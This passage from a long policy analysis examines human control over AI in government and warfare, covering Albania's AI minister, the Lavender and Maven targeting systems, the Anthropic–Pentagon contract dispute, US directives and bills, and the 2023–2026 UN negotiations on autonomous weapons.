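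Albania has formally met the condition that a person be responsible, because the decree names Prime Minister Rama. But he cannot know the details of every tender, and the tracing condition was meant to expose cases where someone is responsible without such knowledge. The official who reviews a tender should therefore also be responsible for it.

A commander keeps control over a loitering missile partly by restricting it to a few square kilometres for half an hour. The nearest equivalents in government are limits on subject matter, the number of cases, and how long the permission lasts. For example, a ministry might let a system evaluate bids for office furniture but not for hospitals, and the permission might expire after a year unless parliament votes to renew it.

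The limit on cases per reviewer follows from how long review takes. If an agency runs 2,000 tenders a year and an expert must check the system's work at four stages of each, that makes 8,000 checks. One expert working 220 eight-hour days a year would face about 36 checks a day and have 13 minutes for each, far too little time to read a set of technical specifications. Ten experts would have more than two hours for each check. A rule that requires "human review at each stage" permits either arrangement unless it also caps the number of cases per reviewer.

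Italy's Senate had no such cap in 2015, when Senator Roberto Calderoli used software to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. Considering them at one minute each would have taken the Senate more than 150 years. The Senate's president refused to admit them.

War has no real counterpart to public justification and removal from office. A superior can relieve a commander and a court can convict one, but the people under attack have no say in either. In a democracy, the people who live under a decision can remove whoever made it, but they need to know who chose and why. "The system recommended it" is not a reason that a voter can weigh. In Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, the researcher and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia worries that a machine offering the "right" answer prevents any deliberation. This could happen even if a minister signs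 every document.

Legislators have to be told about AI use before they vote, but Porto Alegre's councillors were told afterwards. A newly elected government should also be able to inspect any AI adviser it inherits, change its instructions or switch it off. If the new ministers are left with the same system, with the same aims and a supplier they can't dismiss, the election has changed less than it should.

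Voters in most countries can't remove judges, and shouldn't be able to over a single ruling. Judges are instead held accountable through published reasons and appeals. If a judge picks the outcome and software then writes the justification, a higher court will review reasons that the judge may never have had.

### The case for automating rule-bound decisions

None of these arguments implies that a person must make every official decision. If a statute raises all pensions by the rate of inflation, there is nothing to deliberate about, and an official who recalculates each pension adds only delay and the occasional mistake. Software can apply the rule to everyone on the same day and without favouritism.

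The benefit from consistency can be very large. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88 percent. Differences in the cases can hardly explain such a gap. But an asylum claim depends on credibility and on a judgement about future danger, and a rule that limits automation to routine decisions leaves such judgements to people, who are most inconsistent in making them. Where a statute settles everything, officials already tend to agree, so automation mostly makes decisions faster.

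Favouritism can also move to an earlier stage. Suppose two companies bid for a contract, and the authority gives up to 60 points for price and up to 40 for quality. The price points fall proportionately as a bid rises above the lowest one.

| | Bid A: €1 million, quality 50% | Bid B: €1.2 million, quality 80% | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points for price, 40 for quality | 60 + 20 = 80 | 50 + 32 = 82 | B |
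| 70 points for price, 30 for quality | 70 + 15 = 85 | 58.3 + 24 = 82.3 | A |

The scoring arithmetic follows fixed rules, and automating it would stop an official from falsifying the calculations. But the winner depends on the weights, and someone also has to judge quality. A corrupt official would gain more by influencing the weights or the specifications, which is hard to detect because several choices are reasonable. Diella's planned role includes setting specifications and price limits, so human review matters most for those decisions.

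Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts, and some were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, approved of automation for large, standardised procedures that involve no discretion, but ruled for the teachers because nobody could establish how the algorithm had reached these results. In a second judgment that year, the court added that a person must be able to check and overturn an automated decision.

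Its position seems about right. Full automation is defensible if the law fixes the outcome, the facts are easy to verify, the authority publishes the rules, and a person with real power handles complaints. Robodebt would have failed the second condition because it relied on averaged incomes.

A government that mainly wants to reduce favouritism can also use other methods. According to Rama, the share of Albania's procurement procedures negotiated directly with a supplier, without competition, fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year, before work on the new AI system began.

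## Targeting software in war and the rewriting of US rules, 2023 to 2026

Several armed forces now use software to recommend targets, while people order the attacks. An officer who approves whatever target the software proposes is in much the same position as a minister who signs whatever a computer drafts, except that the officer may have only seconds to decide and an air strike cannot be undone. Most definitions of autonomous weapons do not cover this use of software, because they were written for machines that fire by themselves.

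American policy has the same gap. The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If a program picks out a house and an aircraft drops a guided bomb on it, the bomb is at most semi-autonomous, because it goes where the crew sends it, and is therefore exempt from the senior review. The program arguably falls outside the directive altogether because it doesn't fire anything.

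### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. By their account, Lavender rated most of Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and called himself a "stamp of approval". The main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no female members. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then let officers rely on the list.

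The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Both sides therefore accept that the system existed and that analysts used it. They disagree about whether it predicted who was a militant and how much its output was checked. The officers are anonymous, and nobody has published records that would settle the dispute. But the officers' accounts are detailed, while the army's reply mostly describes its rules, which are weak evidence of what officers did under pressure.

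If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and checking that the target was male could not catch a man mistaken for someone else. One officer would need about 206 hours to spend 20 seconds on each name, while 200 officers could spend an hour on each in a little over three weeks of eight-hour days. Analysts can check who a person is beforehand, even though a strike may depend on where that person is at a given minute. The duty of precaution requires what is feasible, and it is therefore hard to argue that a longer check was not feasible.

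Lavender had a human in the loop by any of the usual definitions. The test that the EU's Court of Justice applied to credit scores would be more useful here, although European data protection law does not govern Israeli targeting. Under that test, producing a score counts as the decision if whoever acts on the score draws strongly on it. If officers drew on Lavender's list as strongly as Abraham's sources say, the decision about who was a militant had been made before any officer looked at the list.

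### Maven and the strike on Minab

The American counterpart is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage automatically. Palantir now supplies a version that combines imagery, sensor data and intelligence reports to help staff find and choose targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell that needed some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would allow 72 seconds per decision if 20 people shared the work equally.

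The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military has confirmed using AI in the war and says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, *Newsweek* reported in November 2026. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

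Maven's part in the war is known mainly from press reports. *Newsweek* reported that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the military used the AI company Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The first figure counts targets struck and the second counts targets identified, and neither shows how many proposals officers rejected or how long they spent on each. Press reports citing US officials attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

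*Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had in the Minab strike.

These statements could all be true. Software can work as designed and still display an old record that lists a school as a military building. An officer who checks the proposal against the same record will confirm it, just as a caseworker applying Robodebt's formula would have confirmed the debt. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the officer needed a recent image of the site more than another approval step. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can tell whether the error came from the data, the software or the people.

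### A contract term on autonomous warfare

The day before the war began, the US government cut ties with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

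The two wordings differ because autonomous weapons are lawful in the United States. No statute bans them, and the Pentagon's directive only requires approval for some of them. The use Anthropic ruled out was close to the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes that use as Claude identifying an object as a military target, determining that the criteria for an attack were met, and launching the strike. Anthropic's restriction therefore had the same gap as the directive. It apparently left the military free to have Claude propose targets for officers to approve, the use later reported from Iran.

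Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

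The Pentagon's worry was reasonable. A commander can't plan around software that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on American weapons. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and the government went much further. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

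The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing, so the company had to sue in two courts. The courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had denied it a hearing before imposing the measures. It also found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

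In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation, with one of the three judges dissenting. The court concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions on regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

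The courts also saw the technical risk differently. The California court stressed that the ban on autonomous warfare existed only on paper, since Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor directly see how the military used Claude. The Washington court pointed out that Anthropic also trains restrictions into the model, which had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Training can make a model refuse some requests, but Anthropic would have had no reliable way to know if the military was breaking the contract.

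Neither court decided whether a person must control an autonomous weapon. Both accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so even Anthropic's victory in California would not require the military to accept the term.

Other companies accepted the Pentagon's wording. Press reports in February said that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI agreed to all lawful purposes and published part of its contract, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause alone adds little, because it forbids only what another rule already forbids. But the contract cites the directive by its January 2023 date, and OpenAI says this holds the Pentagon to the policy as it stood then, even if the policy later changes. If so, the 2023 rules could still apply to OpenAI's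 models after being repealed. A court might not agree, and to enforce the rules OpenAI would first have to learn that the military had broken them.

### An overdue directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that insisted on Anthropic's term would now risk losing work across the national security agencies.

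The Pentagon had not released the new directive by late September, according to the Washington Post report that Yu relays, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum gives some indication of what might change. It does not use the 2023 directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the memorandum, the update must instead ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also calls for systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed.

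A chain of command establishes who gave an order and who answers for it, but not whether that person thought about the target. A commander who approves 1,000 targets without reading them is still in the chain of command, and the system is controllable if someone can correct it after the first mistake. The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to remove the judgement standard, and the new directive may well keep it, but a directive without that standard could still comply with the memorandum.

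In a letter to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

The Pentagon also plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

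### What Congress might add

Congress could make the standard law, so that the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act that would do this. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explains what it requires. People must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A Harpy without an abort link would probably fail these requirements, although it could pass the senior review under the 2023 directive.

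The draft would also write that review into law and create a register of failures and near misses. At the same time, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Enforcement may be weak because the draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

The House committee's draft gives the Pentagon more discretion but covers more kinds of software. It would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including the development of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Maven fits that description. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would instead treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

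The House approach seems more workable. Under the think tank's proposal, software like Maven could need the same approval procedure as a missile. But a missile's design is fairly settled by the time officials approve it, whereas engineers may change targeting software every week, and each change could require a new approval. The House's rule about influence applies to what the software does, whichever version is running. Its weakness is that the Pentagon would write the guidelines.

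Neither draft was law in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, was still a bill, and Congress may change or drop any of these provisions before passing the bill.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easiest to promise human control over nuclear weapons, because almost nobody argues that a computer should be able to start a nuclear war, and no military would gain much from being allowed to let one do so.

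In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's published account. The next month Congress declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The provision is only a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

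A framework issued with the Biden administration's national security memorandum of October 2024 set a firmer rule. It forbade agencies to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which, read literally, includes the framework. The new memorandum also orders a classified annex and a separate policy on AI in national security systems, either of which might contain a replacement rule.

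The Senate draft would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would be binding, but it covers less than the old framework because it leaves out the steps that inform the decision. If software reports incoming missiles, rates its confidence at 95 percent and drafts three responses, and the president picks one within ten minutes, that satisfies the Senate draft because a person made the decision. The old framework would also have required a person to take part in assessing the warning, which is where a false alarm would have to be caught. The committee did not adopt a separate ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand.

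Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America, but no written statement from the talks recorded this. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported.

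Bessent's version is far broader than the Lima statement because it applies to all military decisions, but it sets a weaker standard, since a person can be "involved" without having "control". The commander who launches a Harpy is involved, and so was the officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender's list. The Lima statement remains more useful for nuclear weapons. The governments could put the new version in writing through the bilateral dialogue on AI that Washington announced after an earlier summit in September.

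### Directive, statute, contract and pledge

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | The department's leadership, without asking Congress | Superiors within the department |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | The president and agency heads; it gives nobody rights in court |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, through budgets and hearings; courts, if someone has standing to sue |
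| Contract term | Both parties together, though the government can end the contract and buy elsewhere | The supplier, by suing or withdrawing, if it finds out about a breach |
| Spoken pledge | Either leader, at any time | Nobody, though the other country may stop keeping its side |

A statute is the hardest of these to undo, and it can bind the president as well as the defence secretary. But American courts would rarely hear claims from people harmed by a strike abroad, so enforcing even a statute would depend mostly on Congress asking questions. A supplier could go to court to enforce a contract term, but it might not know whether the term had been broken. Amodei, for example, didn't know whether his own company's model had played a part in the Minab strike.

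Congress can ask useful questions only if the military keeps records. The Senate draft would require records of how targets are chosen, most clearly for autonomous weapons, while the House draft extends to software that only makes recommendations. An act that combined the two would let investigators of a strike like the one at Minab see what the software had proposed, how old its information was and what the officer did in response.

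## Negotiating an international text on autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

An act of Congress would bind only the American military. A rule shared with Russia, China and India would have to come from talks that all of them attend. The main ones take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts that any of them can join. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a sentence that all the others want.

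Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the group's early work, which led to guiding principles that the parties endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and the interaction between people and machines should ensure that the weapons comply with international law. That year, the group also described human judgement as "essential" to compliance, but neither this statement nor the principles specify what a commander must do before launching a Harpy.

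In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that wanted a ban could work on the same text as those that wanted nothing binding. The group met for thirty days over three years. After each round, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text.

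### From a ban to a need

The November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch. Theّterm "context-appropriate" left plenty of room to argue about how much control a given setting required, but a state that launched a weapon nobody controlled would clearly have broken the rule, even if the weapon hit only lawful targets.

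By 18 December 2025 the prohibition had gone. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should ensure" it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations;
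- effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, for example through limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements;
- safeguards so that the weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

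This list is more useful to an engineer than the 2024 prohibition would have been. It resembles the practical limits that Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020, and it would allow a Harpy without an abort link if the weapon could destroy itself. Read literally, the last measure would also keep these weapons from being aimed at people, a use the Red Cross wanted to ban in 2021. But the measures are only advice, because they are worded with "should".

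The word "needed" is also weaker than it sounds, because it makes human judgement a means of complying with the law. A government could therefore argue that its latest weapon complies without much human judgement during the attack. The 2024 prohibition would have ruled out that argument.

Parts of the draft were strong. It prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and attacks on civilians. States "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, although they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The draft generally used strong verbs for duties that most states already accept. For example, states "must" ensure individual accountability in line with their existing obligations, but they only "should" provide interfaces that operators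 can understand. Designers "must" take all the draft's prohibitions and measures "into account", which requires designers to consider them but not necessarily to follow them.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires legal reviews of new weapons, but several major military powers, including the United States and India, never joined that treaty. The December draft therefore said that states "should" conduct these reviews.

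### Defining the weapon

The group spent much of its time defining what it was regulating. The table compares four versions of the definition. The first comes from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and the third from a working paper by the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026).

| Version | How the parts fit together | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Identifies "and/or" selects a target, and engages it |
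| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" | Can identify, select and engage a target |
| Earlier 2026 draft | Weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" | Can identify, select and engage a target |
| Final report, September 2026 | Weapons and components "operating together" | "Is capable of" all three steps, and of engaging the target "in a way that results in loss of life" |

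This is paragraph 25 of the final report, and the system must be able to do these things "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Removing "and/or" narrowed the definition. If officers identify forty enemy vehicles and a drone chooses which to attack, the drone selects its target but does not identify it. The 2024 wording covers such a drone more clearly than the later versions do.

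On the last day of the talks, In den Bosch tried to prevent a further narrowing, since the words about loss of life could be read to exclude any weapon aimed at equipment. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the group had worked on the understanding that "is capable of" governs everything that follows it, including the way the system engages a target. A weapon that can kill is therefore covered even when its user sends it against an unattended radar. The weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered and rejected proposals based on them.

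The definition covers the automatic mode of the Patriot, a defensive system built to shoot down missiles and aircraft, because the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. In 2003 it killed the crews of two friendly aircraft. A definition based on purpose might have left this mode out, and the report leaves open whether a future text will exclude it.

A test of capability also settles some cases that the American directive leaves unclear. If Anduril's Altius drone or the Turkish Kargu-2 can carry out a whole mission by itself, paragraph 25 covers it even if an operator always makes the final decision to attack. But capability is much harder to observe than use, and a software update can change it quickly.

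In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, rather than a category within which the system finds its own targets. The Pentagon's 2023 glossary makes almost the same distinction, between a formation of tanks and a class of tank, and a Harpy counts as autonomous under both definitions.

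The two understandings are hard to combine. A swarm might be able to hunt for any tank in a region, while the officer launching it has chosen one formation. The swarm is an autonomous weapon if judged by its capability, but may not be if judged by what the officer has chosen. In den Bosch asked that the sentences be read "together and consistently", but that request leaves open which should prevail.

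Nobody objected when he invited comments. If a later treaty repeats paragraph 25, lawyers could cite his statement as evidence of what the drafters meant, although a government could reply that it agreed only to the words in the report. The transcript was also generated automatically, and the United Nations does not treat it as an official record.

### Sari's criticism

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the definition a mixed success, objecting mainly to the phrase "operating together". The older term, "functionally integrated", suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so on that reading the station was not part of the system.

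Components can "operate together" much more loosely. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, software elsewhere may classify it, and whichever drone is nearest may attack it. An hour later, a different sensor and drone may do the same jobs. Sari argues that it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The word "capable" makes this problem worse, because a component might count merely for being able to contribute to an attack. States might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon under Article 36, and it is unclear whether they intended this.

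In den Bosch answered that the new wording "ultimately conveys the same meaning" while avoiding terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this, with good reason. Delegations would hardly have spent the final week replacing one phrase with another if they all thought the two meant the same thing.

Still, the looser wording is better suited to covering software like Maven. A targeting program does not fire anything itself, so a definition limited to what a weapon needs to work might not cover it. Under paragraph 25, the program, the sensors and an armed drone could together form an autonomous weapon if the whole chain can run without an operator intervening. The definition does not apply if the chain always stops for an officer's approval, however quickly the officer gives it, so Lavender, as Israeli officers described it, would be outside the text.

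### The last week

The group began its final session on 31 August 2026. The document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that in den Bosch circulated new suggestions for paragraph 25 on the first day and a revised draft of the whole report on 3 September, the day before the session was due to end. On 4 September, American and Russian opposition still put an agreement in doubt, according to Le Poidevin's Reuters report, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). That afternoon in den Bosch suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats keep working past the deadline. The group adopted the report by consensus, with 4 September as its official date. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal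 autonomous weapons* (2026).

The final report no longer relies on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations referred to its standard as "control and human judgment". On a strict reading, "human" now describes only the judgement, which might let a state count an automatic safeguard as control. But France and Italy both told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report recognises human control, though Italy added that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". The new phrase also suits the United States, which has long argued that judgement matters more than control.

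In den Bosch described the standard to the same meeting as a requirement that serves compliance with international law, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate spoke of the "necessity" for control and human judgement in upholding that law. This wording is much closer to the word "needed" from December 2025 than to the ban of November 2024. The report still mostly prohibits what the law of armed conflict already prohibited.

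The report omitted other parts of the December draft. France said it lacked provisions on legal reviews of modified weapons, limits to a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical aspects of testing, and putting accountability into practice. The United States agreed that the group had not settled when modified weapons need a new review. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

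The limit on changing mission parameters is probably the most serious of these losses. A commander who sets an area, a duration and a type of target has some control even over a weapon that nobody can recall. If the weapon can then change those settings, the commander's decision no longer limits what it can do. France's policy treats a weapon that can change its operating rules as fully autonomous. On the last afternoon, Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph that apparently dealt with mission parameters. Either the negotiators cut the limit that evening, or France considered the remaining text too weak to count as one.

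Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes" that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced at the last minute. Løvold (2026) names Russia and the United States in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The newsletter accuses both countries of chipping away at the September report until it was heavily watered down, and describes the process as "death by a thousand paper cuts", linking to a *Washington Post* article of 26 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

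Some wording became firmer. According to Türkiye, the paragraph on legal reviews now used "must" instead of the December draft's "should". This change could have strengthened control before a weapon enters service, but Türkiye explained why it did not think the word created a duty.

### Türkiye's reading of "must"

Before the evening session, the Turkish delegate read a long statement and asked for it to appear in the record. The delegate said Türkiye would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and that "must" reflected obligations each state already had under the treaties it had joined. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading "must" does not oblige it to review weapons under Article 36.

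In the statement, Türkiye also said that accepting the wording did not mean accepting it as settled customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Türkiye added this because, if 128 governments agree that states "must" do something, a lawyer may later cite their agreement as evidence of a customary rule.

Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the law of armed conflict. This reading removes most of what campaigners hoped to gain, because if the references add nothing to existing law, they give a government that thinks existing law permits a weapon no reason to reconsider. Türkiye also said that the references do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, which is reasonable and consistent with almost every serious definition.

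Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. This is understandable for a country that exports drones, but under a definition based on capability, the software may be the only evidence of whether a weapon like the Kargu-2 is autonomous.

The statement does not bind other governments, and Türkiye could have blocked the report instead of playing down its significance. Such statements are one drawback of consensus, because every government accepts the same text and some then put on record that it requires nothing new of them.

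### What states wanted next

The group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, in November, endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting in September, governments said how they wanted it to continue. An ambassador from Peru, who was to chair the conference committee on autonomous weapons, called the report a solid foundation for further work and promised to run the committee impartially.

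Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It regarded human control as important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It also pointed to the advantages of autonomous weapons, which it believed could reduce harm. It wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

The United States praised the report, including its paragraphs on control and judgement, and asked for more time. It suggested a mandate of several years with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Much of this work would be useful, and a treaty on such a technical subject would need it, but the plan would also postpone the decision on whether to have a treaty.

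European governments differed mainly in how hard they would push. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. France said it could support negotiations and would also work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report and that all states could support, but did not say whether the result should be binding.

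China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. India preferred structured deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies. South Africa wanted negotiations, but only within the CCW, because it thought competing forums would deepen the divisions. Panama proposed limiting the group's meetings to five days if it was only going to repeat earlier discussions.

By then many states supported negotiation. Forty-two had delivered a joint statement at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of its parties.

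### The Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding protocol and finishing by 2028. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed this proposal early in the week, and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

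The wording then changed as follows, by Løvold's account of the closed meetings.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
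| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Square brackets in a draft text mark words that at least one delegation has not accepted. An objector gives up nothing by keeping the brackets, while supporters have to offer something to have them removed. Here the supporters gave up "protocol" in the hope of keeping "negotiate", and then lost "negotiate" as well. The Russian delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, and it was also an effective bargaining position, because nobody in the room could change the delegation's instructions.

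The final version gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Jurist reported on 22 November that the states had put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, and that the group is to recommend one. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia had raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology.

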